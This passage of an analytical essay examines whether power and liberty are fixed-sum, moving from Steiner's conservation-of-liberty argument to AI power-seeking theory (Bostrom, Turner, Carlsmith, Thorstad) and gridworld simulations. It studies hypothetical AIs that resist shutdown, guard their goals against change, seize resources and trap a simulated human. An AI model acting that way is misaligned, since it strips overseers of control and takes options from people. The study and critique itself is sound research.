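Read concedes that people who mainly want fame or status will usually gain at one another's expense, as with Hobbes's glory, though two people can both be satisfied if each believes that he is the better one and nothing forces them to find out who is. He also accepts that people can rarely gain power together when their power is very unequal to begin with.

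Read's largest concession concerns war. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote that in war, whatever is good for one side is equally bad for the other. Both sides may want to avoid ruin, but they find it very hard to act on that shared interest once the fighting has started. If a state's power in peacetime is just its chance of winning a future war, then power is constant-sum in peacetime too. Read thinks we should neither accept nor dismiss that argument quickly.

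He also asks what should count as a shared gain in power. A slave whose owner feeds him well has benefited, but he hasn't gained much power, because the benefit depends entirely on the owner. But if everybody had to gain power, almost no reform would count, because almost every reform takes some power from the people who had the most. Read doesn't say where to draw the line, and he admits that nobody has yet worked out an adequate variable-sum theory. His review gives good reasons to think that the total can change, but it doesn't offer a way to measure it.

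### Steiner's law of conservation of liberty

Steiner's *An Essay on Rights* (1994) contains a more exact argument for a fixed total. It concerns freedom, which he defines more narrowly than power-to. In his view, you are unfree to do something only if another person's action makes it impossible. In Morriss's locked-room example, Abel is unfree to leave if someone locked him in, but merely unable to leave if the wind blew the door shut.

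*Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) summarises the main steps, and other works quote parts of the original. Put in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. Every particular act needs particular physical things at a particular time. Digging this garden at noon needs a spade and the garden at noon.
2. You are free to do the act if you control those things, or would control them if you tried to do it.
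3. If you don't control a thing, someone else does.
4. If one person controls a thing, nobody else controls it at the same time.
5. So if one person is free to do a particular act, everyone else is unfree to do it. Transferring things from one person to another moves freedom around without adding any.

Steiner calls the result the law of conservation of liberty. It means that there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty".

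*Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, an essay by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, points out that the abolition of slavery in the United States gave the slaves freedom but also took some from their owners, who could no longer beat them or force them to work. Steiner's law has the surprising implication that the gains and losses were exactly equal.

Even if abolition left the total unchanged, it greatly improved the distribution of freedom. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), David Schmidtz finds the law unconvincing, but he notes that it would rule out one bad argument, that taking away some people's liberty is justified because it increases the total.

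The political philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed with Steiner that one person's property limits other people's freedom. In *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, Freiman quotes Cohen's example of a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Bristol. She is able to walk onto the train, but someone would physically stop or remove her. Cohen concludes that her lack of money is a lack of freedom.

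It isn't obvious how to add up freedoms so that the total stays constant. Steiner wants to count unfreedoms as well as freedoms, and one way is to subtract them. If you put a can of beer in your refrigerator and have one neighbour, you gain a freedom to fetch it and he gains an unfreedom, so the total changes by 1 − 1 = 0. But with two neighbours, the total changes by 1 − 2 = −1, so every new can makes the group less free.

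We can also measure a person's freedom by dividing the number of acts she is free to do by the number she is either free or unfree to do. Suppose there are *N* possible acts, and exactly one person is free to do each of them. If person *i* is free to do *F*ᵢ of the acts, her score is *F*ᵢ/*N*, and everyone's scores add up to *N*/*N* = 1. This total is the same for any number of people, but the scores are shares, so it would still be 1 if there were a million times as many possible acts.

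### Things that nobody controls

Sometimes nobody controls a thing. Suppose two armies face each other across a field, and each would shoot anyone who tried to plough it. Nobody is free to plough the field. If both armies go home, the farmer who lives there becomes free to plough it, and nobody loses that freedom.

More than one person can also be free to use the same thing. Steiner counts things you would control if you tried, and Kramer (2003) argues that we can't know whether someone is free without asking how others would respond. Suppose a bus has one empty seat and two standing passengers who don't want to sit down. Either would get the seat if she tried, so both are free to take it, and the one seat gives them two freedoms.

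If one passenger then decides to grab the seat whenever the other moves towards it, the other is no longer free to sit. The first passenger was already free to sit, so she gains no freedom, and the total falls from two to one.

Schmidtz makes a similar objection to one of Steiner's examples. Steiner says that the tennis players Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990 but couldn't both have been free to win, because they couldn't both succeed if they tried. Schmidtz replies that being free to do something requires that nobody would stop you, not that everybody could do it at once. For example, each player was free to concede a match between them, even if they couldn't both concede it.

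Steiner could insist that people are free to do only what they can do no matter what others do. On that view, if either passenger could keep the other out of the seat, neither is free to sit in it, and the total is zero. The same seat can therefore provide two freedoms, one or none. It provides exactly one, as the law requires, when one person has exclusive control of it.

### Neighbours who pool their tools

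Cohen gave an example of how people can gain freedom by giving up some exclusive control. Two neighbours each own household tools that the other lacks. At first, neither may use the other's tools without permission, even when the owner isn't using them. They then adopt a rule that each may take a tool the other isn't using, but must return it as soon as he has finished or the other needs it.

Cohen argues that this increases their freedom to use tools. He accepts that each may have to go next door to fetch his own drill and can no longer charge the other for borrowing it, but he thinks these losses will probably matter less than having more tools to choose from.

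Suppose Ann owns a drill and Ben owns a saw, and each uses their own tool on two days out of ten. Without the rule, each can use only their own tool, on any of the ten days, which makes 20 days of access in total. With the rule, each can also use the other's tool on the eight days when its owner doesn't need it. The total rises to 20 + 8 + 8 = 36 days of access, although nobody has bought a tool.

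Ann and Ben still can't use the drill at the same time, so the tools can never provide more than 20 days of use. But the tools were idle on 16 of those days, so they could be used much more. Ben has lost the freedom to leave his saw on its hook, as Steiner could point out, but Steiner gives no reason why this loss must exactly equal Ann's gain.

Public facilities work similarly. Steiner discusses the liberty to use a public telephone, which other people may block by making calls themselves but not by assaulting you. If a village's only telephone is in use a tenth of the time, anyone who wants to make a call usually can.

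Freiman objects to Cohen's broader case against private property. People who own tools privately are free to pool them, as bakers might with their ovens and flour, but a member of a socialist bakery may not be free to take his share of the equipment and leave. Common property also excludes people, since workers who own a railway's trains together can still stop you from boarding.

He adds that people are less likely to plant a garden if they can't keep others out of it. Similarly, a sharing rule may give Ann and Ben more use of the tools they already have, but they may buy fewer in future if each expects to borrow from the other.

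### New tools and knowledge

Steiner denies that technology has made us freer than the classical Athenians, although it seems to increase freedom without taking any from anyone. He writes that freedom is "a social relation, not a technological one". We can fetch a can of beer from the refrigerator, which no Athenian could do, but he argues that refrigerators also create new unfreedoms. For instance, your neighbour won't let you take beer from his.

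Simmonds (1995) replies in *The Analytical Foundations of Justice* that the Athenians couldn't take beer from your neighbour's refrigerator either. In this example, we can do everything they could, and something they couldn't. Simmonds expects Steiner to answer that no other person prevented the Athenians from taking the beer, so they weren't unfree to take it. But this answer assumes that only other people can limit freedom, which is what the two sides disagree about.

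Even if Steiner's law were true of freedom as he defines it, it wouldn't show that the total of power-to is fixed, because power-to also depends on nature and technology. If everyone gets a refrigerator, everyone can do something new, so everyone's option set grows.

Knowledge is an even clearer case, because many people can use it at once. If Ann learns to preserve fish by smoking it and then teaches Ben, he gains an option and she keeps hers. They don't have to compete for the method, though they may compete for fish and firewood if there isn't enough.

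A law can make Ann and Ben compete over the use of a method. Simmonds mentions intellectual property as a kind of property that concerns neither objects nor spaces. If Ann patented her method of smoking fish, she could stop Ben from using it, even on his own fish in his own smokehouse. His loss would come from the patent, since Ann knew the method just as well before she had one.

### How many acts the same things allow

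Another gap in Steiner's argument is that many acts need several things, and different people may control them, even if he is right that someone controls each thing. If Ann has a bow and Ben has the only arrows, neither is free to shoot. If Ann gives Ben the bow, he becomes free to shoot, and nobody loses that freedom because nobody had it before. Moving a thing from one person to another can therefore increase the number of acts people are free to do.

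Suppose there are four tools, and each pair of tools does a different job. That makes six possible jobs. The number that Ann and Ben can do depends on who has the tools:

| Who has the tools | Jobs Ann can do | Jobs Ben can do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has all four | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ann has three, Ben has one | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Each has two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| They share, and each can use any tool that is idle | 6 | 6 | 12 |

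The last row counts the jobs each could do while the other wasn't working. Together they could do at most two jobs at once, since each job takes two of the four tools.

Among the arrangements without sharing, the total is highest when Ann owns everything. This is a weak argument for monopoly, because Ben gets nothing and a different measure can favour equality. POWER, for example, has diminishing returns when rewards are independent and random, so moving one valley from a hermit with 99 to a hermit with one raises their total. In both examples, the total changes even though nobody adds a tool or a valley.

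Steiner's former student Ian Carter gives a better account of how total freedom can vary. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he treats freedom as a matter of degree and considers which actions a person could perform in combination. In an interview with Costella (2021), published as *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter said this work had led him to ask what it means for someone to have a larger or smaller quantity of action available. On that approach, total freedom would be constant only if the quantity of action available in the world never changed, and the bow and arrows example shows that it does change.

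Carter's approach requires a way to count actions, which is difficult. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* asks whether marrying the person you choose is one action or an enormous number of them. It also borrows the philosopher Will Kymlicka's comparison of London with communist Albania, which denied people the right to vote and to practise their religion but had few traffic lights. If we count every occasion when a law stops someone from doing something, red lights could make London seem less free than Albania.

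Giving important actions more weight causes another problem. In an example of Steiner's, a woman called Blue is free to do two acts worth 10 and 8, and unfree to do a third worth −9. If we remove the restriction and add up the values, her freedom falls from 18 to 9, although she can now do more. Steiner avoids this by leaving acts with negative values out of the count.

Schmidtz's simpler solution is to value the option separately from the act. It would be bad for Blue to jump out of her office window, but being able to jump does her no harm, so the option is probably worth zero. This fits POWER, in which an option the agent would never take adds nothing.

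Zwolinski's essay concludes that, outside easy cases, we can rarely calculate whether total freedom has risen or fallen. This is a difficulty for Carter, but also for Steiner, because nobody can show that a total is constant without some way of adding it up. We can still recognise some gains without an exact total. If Ben learns to smoke fish and everyone else can still do everything they could before, total power-to has increased on any measure that counts his new option.

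### What remains rival

Steiner is right about exclusive control of a given object at a given moment. If Ann has exclusive control of a spade at noon, nobody else can have it then. The same applies to land, fuel and anything else that only one person can use at a time. An agent that gains options by taking exclusive control of such things leaves less for others to control.

But the number of possible acts isn't fixed. It can rise when people share idle tools or learn new skills, and it can fall when two armies keep everyone out of a field. An agent can also gain options from things that nobody else was using. If Ann picks up a spade that Ben threw away years ago, she can dig and he can still do everything he was planning to do, though he can no longer take the spade back.

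## The argument that an AI gathering options takes them from humanity

An agent can gain options by learning something new or by using things that nobody else wants. It therefore isn't obvious that an AI with a growing option set would leave people with fewer options. The argument that it would runs roughly like this:

1. Capable AI agents tend to gather options, whatever their final goals are.
2. Options depend on resources and control that only one party can have.
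3. So the options that AI agents gain are options that humanity loses.

### Where the argument comes from

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, warned that AI systems with harmless goals may still cause harm. He argued that they would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers prevented it. This is a claim about power-to, because resources help a system do whatever it is trying to do.

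In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea with two claims. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI's only final goal might be to calculate digits of pi. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists surviving, keeping their current final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring more resources.

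Even a modest final goal could lead to unlimited acquisition. An agent that wanted 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do.

Nearly all of this is also power-to. Bostrom turns to power-over in his conclusion, where he writes that an agent calculating pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

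Turner and colleagues also define power as power-to, and they prove that in their model most goals favour keeping more options open. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they then conjecture, without proof, that far-sighted agents will usually gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents" around them.

Turner's *Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* is a broader version. It holds that if an agent's goals aren't aligned with ours, the plans that best achieve them tend to be catastrophic for us, because those plans involve gaining power. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys our ability to get what we want, so the conjecture predicts that the agent's search for power-to will give it power-over. It allows for exceptions, such as an unaligned agent that is harmless because its best plan is to do nothing.

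Joseph Carlsmith set out a fuller argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Its six premises are that by 2070:

- people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost
- they will have strong incentives to do so
- agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that only look good enough to use
- some of the badly aligned agents will seek power over humans
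- this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity
- that will be an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith uses "power" in several senses. He expects agents to seek power because it helps them pursue their objectives, which is power-to, but his fourth premise is about power-over. He also writes that humans could end up permanently disempowered "relative to the power-seeking systems" they created, which is about relative position, as in Hobbes's *Elements*. If AI systems' means grew a thousandfold while humanity's doubled, people would fall far behind but could still do more than before. They would be in danger if the AI systems then turned against them, but they wouldn't yet have lost any options.

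### Whether an agent with unknown goals gathers options

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. We know nothing about Sia's desires, so he draws them at random. Each way the world could turn out gets an independent score, and we have no reason to expect any of them to score higher than the others. If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, such as tidying a garden and seizing a power station, she is equally likely to prefer either.

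With three or more actions, she somewhat favours those with more predictable results. In one of Gallow's examples, she has a 38 percent chance of choosing the most predictable of three actions and a 29 percent chance of choosing the least predictable. This preference could even count against making herself more intelligent, since she might not know what she would do afterwards.

The bias is clearer when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose we offer her a different prize on each of ten days. Each day she can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. She takes the first prize only if she wants it more than all the others. If her desires are random, the chance of that is 1 in 10, so nine times out of ten she waits on the first day. Gallow concludes that Sia tends to make choices that allow her more choices later.

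He denies that this amounts to seeking survival or power. Suppose Sia can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and that each time she survives she gets the same choice again. More of her possible futures begin with playing, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Similarly, she might have fewer choices without humans, because other agents often present us with decisions.

Gallow's roulette result depends on scoring each future independently of the others. An agent with a long project to finish would give a low score to nearly every future in which it died early, so it would end the game safely. The result is a good reason not to infer power-seeking from randomness alone, but the goals people give to real agents are not random in this way.

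Tarsney also assumes we don't know an agent's goals, but he is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He compares positions by the probabilities of outcomes an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose that position. The agent may even accept some risk to reach it.

Few real choices are like this, since most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. To adapt his proof, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the agent's chance of an outcome it likes:

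| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent that dislikes only one outcome** | 100% | 92% |
| **Agent that likes only one outcome** | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please chooses A and the picky one chooses B, so we can't say which position is more attractive without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and less so about agents with many powerful rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things they want.

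### Whether they would gather enough to disempower people

Thorstad separates three claims: power may be useful for many goals, agents may pursue it, and they may pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith's conclusion requires the third. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he also cares about fairness and other people, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Gallow adds that stopping to gather resources would slow down an agent that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible.

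Turner's theorems don't show how much power an agent would pursue, because they count goals. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach any one of three other end states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent stays on in the other 18.

Thorstad objects that such a count doesn't tell us how a particular agent will behave. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her. Most ways of shuffling Thorstad's values would therefore have him harm her, but that doesn't make him likely to do it. His upbringing didn't work by shuffling values, and neither does AI training.

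He also imagines adding "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If we add 96 such states to the four above, the agent chooses Dreamland in 96 percent of cases. We could then make most AI agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that one way of counting sheep is much like another, we can no longer draw conclusions just by counting states, which also affects the argument about shutdown.

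This is the same problem as the hermit's hundred spots for her spade, but it doesn't show that shutdown would be as attractive as staying on. An agent that stays on can cure diseases or make paperclips, and people are much more likely to give it goals like those than a goal of counting sheep.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems contain very little about an agent's designers. He also thinks they describe a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to see why it shouldn't. In the later paper, he reports asking GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

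This is reasonable evidence that the model could identify what people would object to, but weak evidence of how an agent would act. An agent may do things in the middle of a long task that it would reject if asked about them beforehand.

### Which of an AI's gains would be people's losses

Even an agent that gathered a great many options might not take them all from people. It could learn how a machine works without anyone else forgetting it, but it couldn't take exclusive control of the machine and leave the owner with that control too. The goals on Bostrom's list differ in the same way:

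| What the AI gains | What people lose |
|---|---|
| Survival | The ability to switch it off, if it can prevent this |
| Protection of its goals | The ability to change them |
| Intelligence | Nothing directly, apart from any chips and energy they would have used |
| Better technology | Nothing directly, since people may be able to use it too |
| Resources | Whatever they would have done with them |

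Control over the AI itself is the clearest case. If an AI can ensure that it keeps running, people can't ensure that it stops, because two parties can't both force incompatible outcomes. This would be true even if the AI used no resources that anyone else wanted.

Better technology can hurt people without taking anything from them. Bostrom mentions the Luddites, handloom weavers who expected mechanical looms to make their skills obsolete. A weaver could still weave after the looms arrived, but he couldn't earn as much from it.

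While someone is using a resource, others can't use it, but people may not want every resource. Bostrom expects that an advanced AI could colonise much of the universe with few resources by launching a probe that copies itself. At first this would take nothing that anyone on Earth was using. But he also notes that others may already have secured everything within reach of an agent that starts late. An AI that took distant galaxies could leave people's present options intact while greatly reducing their future ones.

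Thorstad explains a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of how an agent might decide whether to take resources from people. The model divides a universe into regions, one of them occupied by humans. The agent can use up a unit of order in one region to create a unit in another, and it gives each region a weight. If the human region has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 2, the agent loses 1 and gains 2 for each unit it moves out of the human region, so it moves as many as it can. If we swap the weights, it moves units into the human region instead.

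Thorstad points out that designers would presumably give the human region a high weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would reply that the agent would still rearrange the region to suit its own idea of value, which might not be what the people there want. Those people could then have more resources around them but less control over how those resources are used. In any case, the model can't show that resources are rival, because it assumes that each unit can serve only one region.

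Tarsney gives a case in which nobody's power reduces anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza in Tarsney's sense, which counts what a person could bring about given how the others will behave. He thinks power must be at least partly rival when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

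None of the friends can *force* a choice of toppings, since the others could stop deferring. If absolute power means being able to force any outcome, only one agent can have it. By Tarsney's argument, an AI with a real chance of gaining this kind of power would have the strongest reason to seek it. If it succeeded, nobody else could force anything it opposed.

### What happens when goals are completely opposed

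In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner was mentoring, extended POWER to games with several players. Given a strategy for each player, a player's POWER is the highest average reward it could get by changing only its own strategy, averaged over the goals it might have. This measures what a player can reach given what we expect the others to do.

His main theorem is about constant-sum games. If the players' rewards always add up to *c*, then

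sum of the players' POWER ≥ *c*

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Each player's POWER is the best it could do on average against the others' strategies, so it is at least what the player actually gets on average. What the players actually get adds up to *c*, so their POWER adds up to at least *c*. Total POWER equals *c* only if every player is already doing the best it can against the others' strategies, which is a Nash equilibrium.

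In matching pennies with a stake of 1, the loser pays the winner, so *c* is zero. If both always play heads, the coins match and Ann wins 1 each time. Ben could win 1 each time by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If each randomly plays heads half the time, neither can do better than break even, and the sum is zero.

| How often they play heads | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
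|---|---|---|---|
| Both always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ann 50%, Ben 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Ann improves her play by choosing heads 50 percent of the time instead of 75, her POWER stays the same and Ben's falls, because he can no longer exploit her preference for heads. Stavrianos compares this to a chess game between two beginners. Either could win by playing perfectly, so both have the power to win, although they can't both do it.

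A player can lose POWER in this way and do better. When both players always play heads, Ben has a POWER of 1 but loses every round. If they both mix heads and tails evenly instead, his POWER drops to zero and he breaks even.

When both sides play well, the theorem makes precise the claim that one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, if Ann sees Ben's coin before she chooses, her POWER rises from 0 to 1 and his falls from 0 to −1. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them. This fits the intuition behind Turner's conjecture that agents start to fight over resources only when they are advanced enough.

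Even when agents have opposed goals, their total POWER can change if the amount at stake changes. If two farmers are dividing ten buckets of water and rain gives them four more, the game is still constant-sum, but the sum of their POWER at equilibrium rises from 10 to 14, and both may have gained.

The more serious limit is that the theorem assumes opposed goals, so it can't show that an AI's goals would oppose ours. The rewards must add up to the same total for every combination of goals the players might have. If Ann wants more wheat grown, Ben must want less, and to exactly the same extent. Goals drawn independently at random would almost never be exactly opposed. An AI that wanted to calculate pi wouldn't want people to fail at their own goals. It might want their electricity, but the size of that conflict over one resource would depend on how much electricity there is.

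### What happens when goals overlap

Now suppose Ann and Ben share a farm and want exactly the same thing, the largest possible harvest. Two ditches can bring water to it, and clearing either one takes both of them. The north ditch gives a harvest worth 4 and the south ditch gives one worth 6. At first only Ben knows how to clear the south ditch, so they both work on the north one, and each has a POWER of 4. Then Ann learns how to clear the south ditch:

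| | Ben clears north | Ben clears south |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann clears north** | 4 each | 0 each |
| **Ann clears south** | 0 each | 6 each |

If both now go south, each has a POWER of 6. Only Ann gained an option, but the sum of their POWER has risen from 8 to 12.

Stavrianos suspects that when players have identical rewards, the sum of their POWER is as high as possible. In the example of the two ditches, reaching that maximum also requires coordination. If Ann and Ben both keep going north out of habit, neither can do better by switching alone, so each still has a POWER of 4. A shared goal removes the conflict, but it doesn't guarantee that people will use their new options.

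Both agents must also want the same outcome, not just the same kind of outcome. Two agents that each want to drink as much coffee as possible have similar goals, but they will compete for the coffee. An AI that had learned from people to value its own survival and wealth might likewise be more of a rival to us than one that only wanted to count grains of sand.

The total of the players' POWER is as high as possible when their rewards are identical, and it is fixed at equilibrium when their rewards are opposed. Stavrianos hopes for a general result that covers the games in between. He suggests that we might place a given game in this range by measuring how closely the players' rewards are correlated. A follow-up project compared several ways to measure how well players' goals align, but it didn't link any of them to POWER.

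Applying such a result to AI would require knowing an AI system's goals. In a note later added to Stavrianos's write-up, Turner warns against inferring those goals from the rewards used in training. The rewards shape a system's behaviour, but getting them doesn't necessarily become its goal. Two systems trained with the same rewards could therefore compete with people to different degrees.

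## Simulations of a human and an AI sharing one world

The constant-sum theorem covers only goals that are completely opposed. In 2022, Harris and his colleagues at Gladstone AI studied identical goals and unrelated goals by putting two simulated agents on the same small grid and measuring each one's POWER. Their experiments seem to be the earliest on whether an AI's options reduce a human's, although other researchers had already studied empowerment in groups of agents.

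### How the experiments work

The two agents are simple programs that represent a human and an AI. They move at the same time, and each can step to a neighbouring square or stay where it is. In the first experiments they can share a square, so neither can block the other. A *joint state* is a pair of positions, one for each agent, so a 3 × 3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 joint states.

Each run has three stages:

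1. The researchers draw a goal for each agent. A goal gives every joint state a random reward between 0 and 1.
2. The human learns the best policy for its goal while the AI moves at random. This represents people who have adapted to a world without powerful AI.
3. The researchers freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own goal against it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still.

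They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average the results. The formula for POWER is the same as for a single agent, but the human's score now depends on how well its frozen policy does while the AI follows its learned policy. The AI's score depends on how well its learned policy does against the human's frozen policy.

Harris froze the human's policy because, if both agents kept adapting to each other, they could end up in any of several Nash equilibria, and their POWER would depend on which one.

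But with the human's policy frozen, a low score can mean that the human has failed to adapt rather than lost options. Suppose a woman always crosses a river by the same bridge, and an AI closes it. If she keeps walking to the closed bridge, she gets nothing, even if there is another bridge nearby.

The researchers then calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all joint states. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 means one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. A negative correlation shows that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, but it doesn't show that their total POWER is fixed.

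### Results on a small grid

When the agents had identical goals, their POWER necessarily had a correlation of 1, because they always received the same reward at the same time.

The human had slightly more POWER when the AI stood in the centre, the best position, and the human stood in a corner (0.9206) than when they swapped places (0.9139). The AI had learned how the human moves and could adjust its own moves to suit, while the human couldn't adjust to the AI, so both benefited more from freedom of movement when the AI had it.

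When the goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5. The human had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and less when the AI was in the centre too. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood. Harris calls this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that the agents disagree about which positions are useful as means, although their final goals are unrelated.

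Harris also tried mixtures in which two agents had identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise, so the correlation between their goals equaled that probability. The correlation between their POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

In the mixture, one pair in five has exactly the same goals and the other four have nothing in common, so the result doesn't mean that an AI sharing a fifth of our values would be harmless. Harris notes that the result depends strongly on this way of mixing. He also warns that correlated goals can hide a serious conflict. An AI's favourite states, which it would try to reach directly, could be among the human's worst even if their goals agree about most other states.

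### Results in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, repeated the experiment in a maze with 31 squares, using only unrelated goals. The maze has 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. They then added a rule that the agents can't stand on the same square, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states and lets one agent block the other. These are the correlations between the agents' POWER:

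| Planning horizon | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule against sharing a square reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both lose moves when they stand next to each other. In one comparison, the human stayed in the same place while the AI was either beside it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could share a square, the human's POWER was higher with the AI in the corridor (0.680) than at the junction (0.653). Under the rule, the scores were 0.640 and 0.651, so the human had more POWER with the AI further away. The AI also had less POWER when they were close together, so both agents had an interest in keeping apart.

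For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, where the AI can trap the human by standing at the entrance. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to block the corridor. The human's POWER was low in those joint states.

Standing at the entrance also limits the AI, because it has to stay there to keep the human in. Harris explained to a reader that the AI would rather keep its own options open than block the human, but that it benefits from being *able* to block the human. In this case, the AI's power-over the human adds to its own power-to.

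This effect appeared suddenly when γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers. At lower values, the AI gained no visible advantage from being near the entrance.

### Why unrelated goals led to conflict

The agents on the small grid came into conflict, even though they couldn't block each other and had nothing to use up, because the researchers drew an independent reward for every joint state. As Harris and simonsdsuo point out in a footnote, this means that whenever the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards for the squares around it. How much the human values a square therefore depends on where the AI is, even when the AI is far away.

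We can calculate the size of this effect for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose the human is at the edge of the 3 × 3 grid, where it can make three moves or stay put. If the AI never moved, each of these four options would have a single reward, and the best of four random rewards averages 0.8.

When the AI is in a corner, it has three options, so each of the human's options has three possible rewards, one for each AI move. The human learned its policy while the AI moved at random, so it chooses the option with the highest average reward. Averages of several random numbers tend to be closer to 0.5 than single random numbers are, so the human gains less by choosing, and its POWER is only 0.67. The more options the AI has, the more rewards go into each average, and the less the human can gain.

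The AI doesn't have this problem, because it has learned where the human will go next. It can simply pick the best of its own three, four or five options. With the human at the edge, the scores are:

| | AI in a corner | AI at an edge | AI in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's POWER** | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| **Human's POWER, if it cares where both agents are** | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| **Human's POWER, if it cares only about its own square** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

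If both agents look one step ahead and care where both of them are, the correlation over all 81 joint states is about −0.6, so this effect is large enough to account for the −0.5 that Harris found.

It also has little to do with the AI seeking power. An AI with an unrelated goal is equally likely to prefer any of its next positions, so in this one-step version the human would get the same score if the AI kept moving at random. The human does worse because it cares where the AI is and can't predict it.

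Now suppose that each agent cares only about its own square, and that neither can block the other. The human's POWER then depends only on its own position, *x*, and the AI's depends only on its own position, *y*. We can write them as *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*). The joint states pair every possible *x* with every possible *y* exactly once, so

average of *f*(*x*)*g*(*y*) = average of *f*(*x*) × average of *g*(*y*)

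The correlation between the two agents' POWER is exactly zero because the average of the product of their POWER values equals the product of the averages. This is true for a grid of any shape and for any planning horizon. It is true even if both agents want the same squares, because they can share them.

### What this means for "conflict by default"

Harris and his colleagues conclude that agents with unrelated goals will tend to compete unless someone tries to align them. But the goals in their simulations are unrelated only in the statistical sense that knowing one agent's rewards tells you nothing about the other's. Both agents' rewards still depend on where the two agents are standing.

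The simulations therefore support a narrower conclusion, that agents with unrelated goals tend to get in each other's way if they care about the state of the whole world, including what the other agent does. If they care only about their own situations, their goals alone don't create conflict, but they may still compete if they can block each other or need the same resources.

Some AI systems could have goals about the whole world. An AI that wanted as much of the Earth as possible covered in forest would care what farmers do with their land, but it wouldn't assign a separate random value to every place a farmer might stand. Most goals depend on almost none of the details of what other people are doing, so the random goals in these experiments probably exaggerate this kind of conflict.

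The experiments also leave out competition over resources, because nothing on the grid can run out.

Blocking creates a conflict whatever the agents' goals are, because a human trapped in a corridor can't reach the rest of the maze. But the AI's reasons for blocking depend on its goals. In the simulation, the AI's rewards depended on the human's position, so holding the human in place gave the AI more control over its rewards. If its rewards had depended only on its own position, the AI would have gained from trapping the human only by keeping the human out of its way.

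### Other limits of the experiments

The researchers acknowledge several other weaknesses, including that the human never learns that the AI exists, while the AI knows exactly how the human will behave. When a reader asked how the definition would apply to two evenly matched chess players, Harris replied that it was of little use there. He thinks the set-up is a useful model of a world where AI is already dominant, but not of the period before that.

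Another reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still fight if neither could be sure what the other wanted. Each might protect itself and gather resources in case the other got the job wrong. Harris agreed that his model was of little use for studying this, because the AI in it has complete information about the human's behaviour.

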